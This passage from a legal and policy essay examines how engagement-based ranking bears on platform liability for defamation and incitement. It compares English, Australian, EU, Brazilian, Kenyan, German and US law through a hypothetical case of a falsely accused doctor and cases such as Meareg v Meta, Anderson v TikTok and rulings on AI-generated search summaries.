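One objection is that results matter more than explanations, since patients take medicines that nobody fully understands. Lazar replies that trials can verify a treatment and that a doctor's interests usually align with the patient's, whereas a platform's often differ from its users'. Another objection is that people will game any formula they can read. Lazar accepts this and suggests that companies could explain such details confidentially to the public's representatives.

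Lazar argues that companies govern when they set and enforce the norms of places where much of public life happens, though a sceptic might also deny that a feed governs anyone. Lazar's view is persuasive for a platform that most of a country's publishers and politicians depend on, but much less so for a small hobby forum.

### What a written justification should contain

A company could meet much of this duty by publishing a short document whenever it makes a major change to its ranking. Some laws already require platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but a list of parameters doesn't include the reasons for them. For a higher weight on comments, the document might read as follows:

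| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help friends and relatives talk to each other, and to reverse a decline in commenting |
| Proxy | The predicted chance of a comment, with evidence on how often comments are friendly exchanges between people who know each other |
| Known failures | Quarrels count as conversation, and publishers may provoke them |
| Who bears them | People who prefer to watch quietly, targets of abuse, publishers of non-political material, and voters |
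| Revision | Who can reverse the change, what evidence would make them do so, and when they will next review it |

A company's stated purpose for a ranking change should include its commercial motive, because readers will judge the evidence differently if they know that the company also needs more comments. Before it sees the results, the company should write down the conditions for revising the change, while it has less reason to defend it. Facebook had poor survey results by the summer of 2018 but kept using predicted comments to promote political posts until 2021. If it had committed at the start to review the weight on predicted comments as soon as satisfaction fell, it would have had to reconsider within months.

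## Defamation and incitement: the rules and how ranking bears on them

A company can be open about how it ranks content and still owe damages to someone falsely accused of a crime in a video it recommended. Courts developed the law on defamation and incitement for speakers and publishers, and now have to apply it to companies that write little themselves but influence how many people see what others have written.

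### What the injured person has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages a person's reputation and is "published", meaning that it reaches at least one person other than its target. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court ruling on an activist's claim against Google over its chatbots, lists five elements in Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party, refer to the claimant and cause injury, and the third party must be able to understand it as defamatory. For some kinds of statement, the claimant does not have to prove a specific loss.

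US claimants usually have to show fault as well. In Tennessee, for example, the speaker must have known that the statement was false, recklessly disregarded the truth or negligently failed to check it. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court set this higher standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

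English law is more favourable to claimants on this point, because the defendant has to prove that the statement is true. But under the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss.

Traditional common law also distinguishes between authors, publishers and distributors. An author makes the statement. A publisher, such as a newspaper, decides to issue it and can check it first. Both can be liable from the first copy sold. A distributor, such as a bookshop, passes on works that its staff have not read, and becomes liable only once it knows, or has reason to know, that a work is defamatory. A letter of complaint can give it that knowledge.

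A platform with a recommender system is like a bookshop in that it carries millions of items no employee has read, and like a newspaper in that it decides which items to display prominently. Courts in the United States usually don't have to choose between these comparisons, because Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. Courts elsewhere have to decide how far each comparison applies.

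### Incitement to violence and incitement to hatred

Incitement is speech that urges others to commit violence or another unlawful act. The US test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible "revengeance" at a filmed rally. The government may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent unlawful action and the speech is likely to produce it.

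Someone who urges an armed crowd to storm the house in front of them would probably meet all three conditions. A post saying that a politician "deserves a beating one day" would not, because nothing is imminent. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court applied the test and overturned the conviction of a protester who had shouted about taking the street later, because his words at most urged illegal action at some indefinite time.

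Many other countries also punish incitement to hatred, even without a call for violence. Germany criminalizes inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group in a way that is liable to disturb public peace. In England, threatening, abusive or insulting words can be criminal if they are likely to stir up racial hatred, even if the speaker did not intend to. Kenya's constitutional right to free expression does not cover hate speech, incitement to violence or propaganda for war. A post calling an ethnic group vermin could therefore be lawful in Ohio and criminal in Berlin, but a recommender system might show it in both places.

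Defamation and incitement laws are aimed mainly at the speaker. A platform's liability for carrying the speech is separate, and often depends on what the platform knew.

### What an engagement score leaves out

An engagement score doesn't measure whether a statement is true or what its author intended, and viewers' reactions are a poor guide to either. Suppose two people post videos making the same accusation in the same words, but only one of them is telling the truth. Viewers who know nothing about either case will react similarly, so both videos will get about the same score. Even a comment calling the accusation a lie adds to the comment count.

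Ranking can still multiply the harm. Suppose that one viewer in 100,000 would act on a call to attack somebody. If 500 people see the post, the chance that at least one of them would act is about 1 in 200. If two million see it, the expected number who would act is 20. Under the *Brandenburg* test, ranking can make violence more likely, but a company that wants longer sessions does not thereby intend violence.

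Ranking can also increase the harm done by defamation. A false statement that only a few neighbours would have heard can end the victim's career if ranking spreads it widely, even though ranking did not make it false.

### A false accusation against a doctor

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous user posts a video falsely claiming that Dr Helen Holt, a family doctor, took bribes to prescribe a dangerous drug. The video gets 500 views from the user's followers, then attracts so many comments that the recommender system starts showing it to strangers. Dr Holt complains to the platform on day three.

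| Day | Event | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Followers see the video | 500 |
| 3 | Dr Holt notifies the platform | 600,000 |
| 5 | Two days after the notice | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | Seven days after the notice | 1,800,000 |
| 12 | The platform removes the video | 2,000,000 |

The uploader is the author and would be liable in all four legal systems below, at least for any audience an uploader could foresee. But Dr Holt may not be able to find the uploader, and the platform has far more money.

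**England.** Dr Holt should have little trouble showing serious harm. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must look at a statement's actual effect, including how many people read it and who they were. The ranking therefore helps her case, because two million views are much better evidence of serious harm than 500.

Suing the platform is harder. Under section 10 of the Defamation Act, a court cannot hear a claim against anyone other than the author, editor or publisher if the claimant could reasonably sue one of them instead. Section 5 gives website operators a defence for statements they did not post. Dr Holt can defeat this defence only if she cannot identify the uploader well enough to sue, she has sent a proper notice, and the operator has not followed the procedure set by regulations.

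That procedure gives the platform 48 hours to forward the complaint and the uploader about five days to reply. If the uploader doesn't reply, the platform has another 48 hours to remove the video. The platform here could forward the complaint on day five and remove the video on day twelve without losing its defence, although by then the video would have gained 1.4 million views since the notice. If the uploader objected to removal and supplied contact details, the video could stay up while Dr Holt pursued the uploader.

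Moderating posts does not by itself defeat the section 5 defence, but the Act does not address recommending them. An earlier statute, the Defamation Act 1996, defines an editor as someone with editorial responsibility for a statement's content or for the decision to publish it. Dr Holt could argue that recommending a video to two million people amounts to such a decision. The platform would answer that no person made a decision about this video, and that the statute exempts people who only run the system through which others make statements available.

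Ranking might also affect the time limit, which is normally one year from first publication. The limit can restart if someone republishes the statement in a materially different manner, and the factors a court may consider under the 2013 Act include prominence and extent. If almost nobody watched the video for two years before the recommender system began showing it widely, Dr Holt could argue that the one-year limit restarted at that point.

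**Australia.** Australian law defines publication much more broadly. In *Fairfax Media Publications v Voller* (2021), Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, sued news companies over comments that members of the public had left on the companies' Facebook pages. Australia's highest court, the High Court, held that the companies had published the comments because they had encouraged and helped people to post them. It did not matter that the companies had not known what the comments said.

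In *Google v Defteros* (2022), a Melbourne lawyer sued Google because its search results linked to a newspaper article that he considered defamatory. The High Court held that Google had not published the article merely by helping people find it on someone else's website. The case did not involve sponsored links.

Dr Holt's case is closer to *Voller*, since the platform hosts the video, plays it and invites comments. The platform would probably be a publisher from the first view, and would need a defence. New South Wales and Victoria, among others, introduced a defence for online intermediaries in 2024. An intermediary can use it if the intermediary offers an accessible way to complain and someone takes reasonable steps to prevent access to the material within seven days of a complaint. The deadline here is day ten, so removal on day twelve would be too late. The older defence of innocent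 dissemination could still cover views before the notice.

EU law exempts hosts, meaning services that store what users post, from liability for illegal content they do not know about. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that learns of such content keeps the exemption if it acts quickly to remove it. A host is not neutral enough to qualify if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a marketplace that helps sellers optimize or promote their offers.

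In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), two joined copyright cases, the Court held that a platform does not acquire knowledge of particular illegal videos just because it automatically indexes uploads and recommends videos based on users' profiles. On that reasoning, Dr Holt's platform would owe no damages for the first 600,000 views.

Her notice ends this protection only if the platform can tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the video is illegal. That is often easy with a pirated film and hard with an accusation of bribery, which looks the same whether true or false. She should therefore attach evidence, such as a letter from the medical regulator showing that it investigated the claim and found nothing. A court could also order the platform to take the video down, even while the exemption protects the platform from damages.

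The EU's data-protection law can also make a platform responsible for personal data in its users' posts, as the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* in December 2025. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The Court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to escape that responsibility. Before publishing advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life, it should have checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent.

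A claim that Dr Holt was a drug addict would be sensitive data of this kind, but an accusation of bribery is not. It is uncertain whether the duty extends from marketplaces to video feeds. If it does, a platform could be at fault before anyone complains, and hosts would have to inspect far more of what people upload.

**Brazil.** A 2014 law, the Marco Civil da Internet, made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them, with a few exceptions. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held that this rule gave people too little protection. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they leave it up after a private notice. The court kept the court-order requirement for crimes against honour, which include defamation, but once a court has found a post defamatory, platforms must remove identical copies when notified.

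The Supreme Court made a further exception for content that someone has paid to promote and for content spread by networks of bots. It presumes that the platform is liable for such content even without a notice, unless the platform proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Justice Dias Toffoli had proposed strict liability for content that platforms recommend, paid or not, but the majority did not adopt this. If Dr Holt's accuser paid to boost the video, the platform is presumed liable from the first day, but if the platform's ranking system showed it to the same two million viewers without payment, she needs a court order.

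The following table assumes that the platform forwarded the complaint on day five, received no reply and removed the video on day twelve. It also assumes that Dr Holt's notice was good enough and that she cannot identify the uploader.

| Place | Views for which the platform could be liable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| England | None | It followed the timetable |
| New South Wales or Victoria | About 1.4 million | It missed the seven-day deadline, but was innocent before the notice |
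| European Union | About 1 million | Two days would have been enough to act, if a court agrees |
| Brazil, unpaid | None | No court had ordered removal |
| Brazil, paid promotion | All 2 million | The court presumes liability, and nine days is hard to defend |

In all five rows, liability is independent of how the platform weighted predicted comments. Ranking matters indirectly because it affects the amount of harm and the number of views that accumulate before a deadline.

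### Abrham Meareg's case against Meta

A case in Kenya challenges Facebook's ranking itself. In late 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and falsely linked him to Tigrayan rebels. According to Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, the posts gave his university department and home address, and one urged readers to "drink his blood". Other users quickly denied the claims. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts repeatedly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Eight days after the killing, Facebook replied to his son and agreed that the posts had broken its rules.

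Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International employee who had also been the target of false posts, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional organization. According to the High Court of Kenya's summary in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), they argue that Facebook's algorithm recommends incitement, hate speech and propaganda for war to users in Kenya, that Meta benefits from giving such posts priority, and that it treats African users worse than others. Because they claim violations of constitutional rights, including the rights to life and dignity, and are not asking the court to convict Meta of incitement, they may not have to prove that it intended violence.

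Such a claim would be much harder to make under the *Brandenburg* test. Whoever wrote the "blood" post may have wanted someone to attack the professor, but a court might not regard violence three weeks later as imminent, and would find it hard to attribute that intention to Meta.

The petitioners want an apology, compensation and changes to the algorithm. The proposed restitution fund for victims is $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*. According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*, the petitioners seek fundamental changes to how Facebook selects what each user sees.

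Meta asked the High Court to strike out the case, arguing that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad, that it had no employees in Kenya, and that the dispute was really about Facebook's terms of service, which require claims to go to US courts. On 3 April 2025 the court rejected these arguments. It considered that acts or omissions by content moderators in Kenya might have affected human rights in other countries, and that the claim deserved a full hearing. Because the case raises important and unsettled questions about platforms' responsibility for rights violations, the court also sent it to the Chief Justice, who must appoint at least three judges to hear it. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had promoted the posts or contributed to the killing.

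The case has not reached trial four years after it began. Amnesty International USA reports that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal after the ruling. In October 2026 Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group that supports Meareg, told Goldberg that the Court of Appeal could decide "any day now" whether Kenyan courts may hear the case. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reported that the High Court would hold a hearing on 12 November on Meta's objections to new evidence.

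At trial, the petitioners would have to connect the ranking to the harm. Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its "meaningful social interactions" figures, the measure that rewarded comments in its 2018 feed change. If documents confirm this for Ethiopia, they would be evidence of a deliberate trade-off. But posts also spread when users share them with friends, so the court would need to know how many people saw these posts because Facebook recommended them.

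Meta has said that it employs staff with local knowledge and treats Ethiopia as a high priority, and that fewer than 10% of the population use Facebook. Dark says that Meta had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia at the time of the killing, covering three of the country's 86 languages. Understaffing would strengthen the complaint about moderation more directly than the one about the algorithm, although a company with few moderators has more reason to be cautious about what it promotes.

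### When the company writes the words

Search engines used to only rank other people's pages. Many now also show a summary written by a language model above the links, and a company finds it much harder to argue that this summary is someone else's speech.

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on such summaries on 28 May. When people typed a German publishing company's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the word for "scam". The resulting AI Overview, Google's name for its summaries, began with "Yes" and described dishonest subscription practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, although none of the pages it cited made that connection. The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address and pointed the publisher to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text,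 and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law treats someone who directly interferes with another person's rights more strictly than someone who merely contributes to the interference. For ordinary search results, a search engine is only an indirect contributor. It has to act only after receiving specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first sight, because it cannot check the whole web and people need search engines to use the internet at all. But the Munich court held that Google is directly liable for its AI Overviews, and that the DSA's hosting exemption does not apply, because Google's system evaluates the pages and writes its own answer.

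Google argued that users know they should check the links. The court replied that a self-contained statement, like a headline, can defame someone even if further reading would correct it. It added that if Google were not liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made the false claim. The court banned most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the order is an interim injunction, and *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

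The judgment protects the ordering of links, in any order, but part of its reasoning could also apply to engagement-based feeds. The court stressed that Google controls the algorithms that weigh the sources and that people can use the internet without AI Overviews. Similarly, a platform controls the algorithm that ranks its feed and could show posts in chronological order instead. But the court held Google directly liable mainly because the AI Overview added a false sentence of its own, which a feed does not do.

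US claimants have had mixed results, mostly on preliminary points. In the Hoover Institution discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), legal scholars argue that Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for statements its own AI generates. Claimants must still prove the ordinary elements of defamation, including fault.

Robby Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He first complained publicly in 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. It treated the letters as possible evidence that responsible people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, which could amount to actual malice.

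That ruling means only that Starbuck's claim could possibly succeed if his allegations are true. Delaware judges assume at this stage that they are, so the court has not made a finding against Google. One allegation is that Google's chatbot generated a statement that it had shown falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not rely on that statement while also claiming that the chatbot habitually generates falsehoods, but the court left the matter for the evidence stage.

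OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. The judge there had evidence that OpenAI warned users about errors, and nothing to show that anyone at the company had reason to expect this particular falsehood. The Delaware court distinguished the case because Google's warnings were not yet in evidence and because Starbuck says he had told Google about the problem.

A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may have a stronger claim than Starbuck because it can point to lost business. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported in January that a federal judge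 had ruled that Google tried too late to move the case out of state court. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable.

### What a platform has to do about notices

All these rules make notices important, so a platform needs a working complaint system. It should accept complaints from people without an account, ask for the exact item and the words complained of, and invite evidence that those words are false. Complaints in any language should reach someone who can act on them. This can go wrong, as it did in Google's exchange with the German publisher, when more than three weeks passed between the first complaint and a request for further details.

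The platform should also decide what happens to a video while staff check it. None of the four legal systems in the doctor's case expressly requires a platform to stop recommending an item as soon as a complaint arrives, and holding it back from recommendations does not count as removing it. But pausing recommendations limits the damage. If the platform had done so on day three and the video had then drawn 500 views a day from people who looked for it, the total on day twelve would have been about 604,500 instead of two million.

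Some complaints are attempts to hide the truth. If Dr Holt had taken bribes, a nurse's video exposing her would lose its audience during those nine days. A pause should therefore be short and apply only when a complaint identifies a specific factual claim and gives some reason to think it false. The platform should tell the uploader, ask for evidence, and resume recommendations if the complaint fails. It should act much faster on explicit threats that include a home address, because someone may die if it wrongly delays, which is far worse than an author losing some reach to a mistaken pause. Every pause must be a constraint on the ranking, because enough predicted comments could outweigh a penalty.

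Finally, the platform should keep records of when each notice arrived, what it alleged, who read it and what they decided. An Australian platform has to prove that someone acted within seven days, and a Brazilian one has to prove that it was diligent. In the Delaware case, Starbuck will have to show what particular people at Google knew, and the judge has not yet seen the letters he sent. Platforms should also record how many views came from recommendations and how many from searches, shared links or followers, because without those figures neither side can show what the ranking contributed. Claims can take a long time to arrive. Meareg filed his petition thirteen months after his father's death, and a company that deleted its ranking logs after ninety days would no longer have had them to show the court.

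## When a US platform answers for what its ranking promotes

If Dr Holt, from the earlier example, sued in the United States, she would probably recover nothing from the platform. Most American courts would dismiss her claim under Section 230, even though the platform had received her complaint. She would have a better chance in a federal court in Pennsylvania, where judges must follow a ruling that treats a feed's recommendations as the platform's own speech.

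Anyone who blames a ranking system for an injury has to get past Section 230, then the First Amendment's protection of free expression, and then the ordinary rules on knowledge and cause. Federal appeals courts disagree about Section 230. Each regional appeals court covers a circuit, usually a group of states, and its rulings bind the federal trial courts there but not other circuits or state courts.

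### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Its central clause forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information" that someone else provided. A service has no such protection for material it helped to create or develop. A separate clause protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Exceptions to the statute include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

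Congress passed Section 230 in response to a libel case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Because Prodigy screened posts for offensive language, a New York court treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. Four years earlier, another court had treated CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, as only a distributor. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about a mass shooting, the majority in New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, described overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as the express purpose of Section 230.

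*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) extended Section 230's protection to companies that already know about a defamatory post. Shortly after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The posts told buyers to ring Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. He argued that America Online was by then at least a distributor that knew what it was carrying. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, held that a distributor is legally a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects both. The judges feared that companies would otherwise delete any post that drew a complaint, whether or not the post was true.

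A notice therefore has much less effect in the United States than in England, Australia or the European Union. In most US courts, the platform in Dr Holt's case could have left the video up for a year after her complaint and kept its immunity.

### The three-part test

Many courts apply a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), under which Section 230 protects a company if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
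2. the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker; and
3. somebody else provided the information.

Almost every website and app provides such a service, so the disputes are about publishing and authorship.

Judges decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by asking what the company would have had to do to avoid liability, whatever the claimant calls the claim. If it would have had to review, remove or demote users' posts, Section 230 usually applies. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles of her. She could not sue Yahoo merely for failing to take them down, but she could sue it for breaking a promise to do so, because anyone who makes such a promise may have to keep it, whether or not they are a publisher.

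In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a car crash sued Snap, arguing that a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed encouraged young people to drive dangerously. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, let the claim proceed because Snap had made the filter and the alleged harm did not depend on anyone's posts. The judges added that the parents could not have sued Snap for showing the boys videos of friends speeding.

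Judges decide authorship by asking whether the company made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect those questions, which allegedly broke housing-discrimination law, but did protect an open box where users could write whatever they liked. Courts have had to decide whether an engagement-based feed makes a material contribution by rewarding some posts with a larger audience.

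### Recommending as publishing

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook had recommended Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a company is still a publisher when it uses an algorithm to match posts with users. The court found that Facebook did not become a co-author of other people's posts by arranging them, even if users had never asked to see those posts.

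The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion that year in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. A man had joined a discussion group about heroin on a website that recommended groups to its users, and the site emailed him when somebody answered his post. He bought heroin from that person, and it contained fentanyl, which killed him. The judges treated both the recommendations and the email as ways of passing on what other people had written.

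*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) arose from the murder of nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. A victim's daughter argued that Facebook's ranking had radicalized the killer. The Fourth Circuit compared the ranking of racist posts to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page articles, and dismissed the case. The comparison explains why ordering posts is a form of publishing, but a newspaper can be liable for printing a false accusation on its front page. Facebook avoids that liability because Congress chose to treat online services differently, and judges disagree about how far Congress meant to go.

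Chief Judge Robert Katzmann, who dissented in part in *Force*, thought Facebook did more than publish when it suggested friends, groups and events, because it was actively creating networks of people. A newspaper that prints an extremist's letter doesn't also introduce the extremist to individual sympathetic readers.

### Recommending as the platform's own speech

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is the main ruling on the other side. TikTok's "For You" feed showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves. She tried it and died, and her mother sued.

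The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous month. The Supreme Court had described a platform's selection and ordering of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provides, so it did not protect TikTok from claims about the recommendation.

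The judges said that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. On this view, a company's immunity for the same video can depend on whether the viewer searched for it. In Dr Holt's case, the platform would lose immunity for views that came from its recommendations but might keep it for views by people who searched for her name. She would still have to prove that the platform was at fault. The *Anderson* ruling only let the case continue and did not find TikTok liable.

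The New York judges in *Patterson* rejected this reasoning. They argued that if ranking turned other people's posts into the company's speech, every service with a ranking system would face liability for every defamatory post, which is what Congress had tried to prevent after *Stratton Oakmont*. They also saw no basis for protecting a company from a defamation claim but not from a product-liability claim over the same posts.

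This objection is serious, but it overstates how much companies would have to pay claimants, who would still have to prove the usual elements of defamation. The cost of defending claims would itself be a serious burden, though. If one in every 100,000 items drew a complaint, a service that recommended a billion items would have 10,000 to investigate, and it might stop recommending anything controversial.

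### The Rohingya case

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 28 April 2026, two Rohingya women from Myanmar sought at least $150 billion from Meta on behalf of themselves and others. They alleged that Facebook's ranking had helped incite the violence that drove them from their villages. Abrham Meareg is pursuing a similar theory in Kenya.

The court illustrated the women's theory with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy story attracts more angry comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, who add more comments. The user sees which post did better and writes more conspiracy stories. The women called the likes and comments "social rewards" and argued that a product that gave them out was defective. They also complained that people could post in Burmese but could not report posts in it.

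The three judges held that Section 230 protected Meta. *Dyroff* had established that recommending is publishing, and the women's injuries depended on what other users had written. Meta also had not made a material contribution to the posts, because it had not asked anyone for hateful posts and the women did not allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular posts. The judges also refused to apply Myanmar's law instead, partly because the women's own expert could not find any case there about a social media company.

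All three judges nevertheless thought that the Ninth Circuit had read Section 230 too broadly in earlier rulings. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that "publisher" should cover decisions such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but not recommendations. She considered *Anderson* correct and urged a larger panel of the court to overrule the earlier rulings. Without them, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya claims.

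Judge Ryan Nelson, who also wrote the main opinion, would restore the old distinction between publishers and distributors, which could revive Zeran's unsuccessful argument. He also doubted that Section 230 should protect recommendation algorithms after *Moody*, but he wanted to wait for a better case to decide the question. In his view, Facebook's 2009 algorithm promoted whatever was popular, whereas a modern feed learns what each user responds to. Berzon replied that a general recommendation is no closer to traditional publishing than a personalized one, and that the complaint described both kinds.

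Nelson expected the women to lose even if Section 230 did not apply, because he doubted that Facebook is a "product" under California's product-liability law. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman, a law professor, criticizes the judges for raising such doubts in a case he considers straightforward under Section 230.

The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The April ruling was still the law on 3 November, when three other Ninth Circuit judges cited it in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a sex-trafficking case. The claimant alleged that Instagram's algorithms had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable people. The judges held that Section 230 barred this claim and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*.

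They did allow her to pursue a claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking. Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily monitoring what users post, so this claim did not treat Meta as a publisher. The Rohingya women had made a similar complaint about reporting in Burmese, but they mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so they lost the right to rely on it. The November decision is not a binding precedent, but it applies *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), which is. A claimant in the Ninth Circuit may therefore have a better chance with a complaint about the reporting tool than with one about the ranking.

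### Protected expression and other people's words

A platform that loses its immunity can still rely on the First Amendment. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of the Supreme Court that choosing and organizing other people's speech for a collection is "expressive activity of its own". A platform does this when it applies its own standards to its main feed, even if an algorithm does the sorting. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

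Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not considering feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also noted that the Court had not settled whether an algorithm that only maximizes engagement expresses anything.

The majority in *Patterson* thought the footnote did not apply, because the claimants alleged that the companies had selected material to maximize the gunman's engagement. This reading is open to doubt, because a company that seeks engagement and predicts it only from users' past clicks may be giving them what they appear to want without having any view about the content. But people chose engagement as the objective and set the weights, and those choices could count as a form of editorial judgement.

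Few feeds respond only to users' behaviour. X, for example, scores posts by how it predicts users will act on them, but also removes spam and violent material. The removals apply a content standard, whereas the weight on replies is the same whether the post is a racist joke or a recipe. A court could protect the removals as expression and still hesitate to protect the weight on replies. The same distinction could decide whether courts uphold state laws that directly restrict engagement-based feeds.

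It therefore helps companies to describe their ranking as a neutral tool that treats every post alike when they defend themselves under Section 230, but as the product of editorial choices when they rely on the First Amendment.

Berzon and the Third Circuit think that if a feed is the company's message when a state tries to regulate it, it should also be the company's message when somebody sues over the harm it causes. The *Patterson* majority saw no contradiction in protecting the company in both cases. It called the result "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" in the companies' favour, since Section 230 would protect them if the speech was somebody else's and the First Amendment would protect them if it was their own.

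Both descriptions can be true, as they are of an anthology. Its editor expresses a view by choosing and ordering the poems, but the poets still wrote them. The First Amendment protects the editor's selection, while Section 230 depends on who provided the information that caused the harm. Nelson accepted that these are separate questions and wrote that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled them.

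The anthology comparison weakens the inference in *Anderson* that because the feed is TikTok's expression, the video is TikTok's speech, but it doesn't show that recommendations always deserve immunity. A platform that recommends a dangerous video to a child also tells her something like "this is for you", which the video's creator never told her.

The *Patterson* majority also goes too far in claiming that either Section 230 or the First Amendment always protects companies. The claimants there conceded that the racist material was lawful speech. The video accusing Dr Holt is not lawful speech, because the First Amendment allows damages for defamation. If recommending the video were the platform's own speech, she could argue that the platform was at fault for continuing to recommend it after she had sent evidence that the accusation was false.

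### Knowing about terrorists in general

A claimant who overcomes both protections still has to prove that the company did something wrong. In May 2023 the Supreme Court decided two terrorism cases on this basis, without ruling on Section 230.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* concerned an Islamic State gunman who killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to an act of terrorism. The family said the companies knew that Islamic State used their services, did too little to stop it and recommended its posts to likely sympathizers.

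The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew in general that terrorists were among their billions of users, but the family did not allege that they intended to help with this attack or gave the group any special treatment. The algorithms matched Islamic State posts with interested users just as they matched other posts with other users. The Court regarded this matching as passive help, and thought the family's theory would make the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere.

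In *Taamneh*, the Court suggested that a platform might be liable if it consciously chose to promote a particular terrorist group's posts. An internal message telling engineers to boost those posts would be strong evidence of such a choice, but a ranking formula that happens to favor them because it gives weight to comments would not be, even if the company knew about the effect in general. The Court was interpreting one federal statute on helping terrorists, however. A negligence claim, such as one over a dangerous video shown to a child, does not require proof that the company meant to help anyone do harm.

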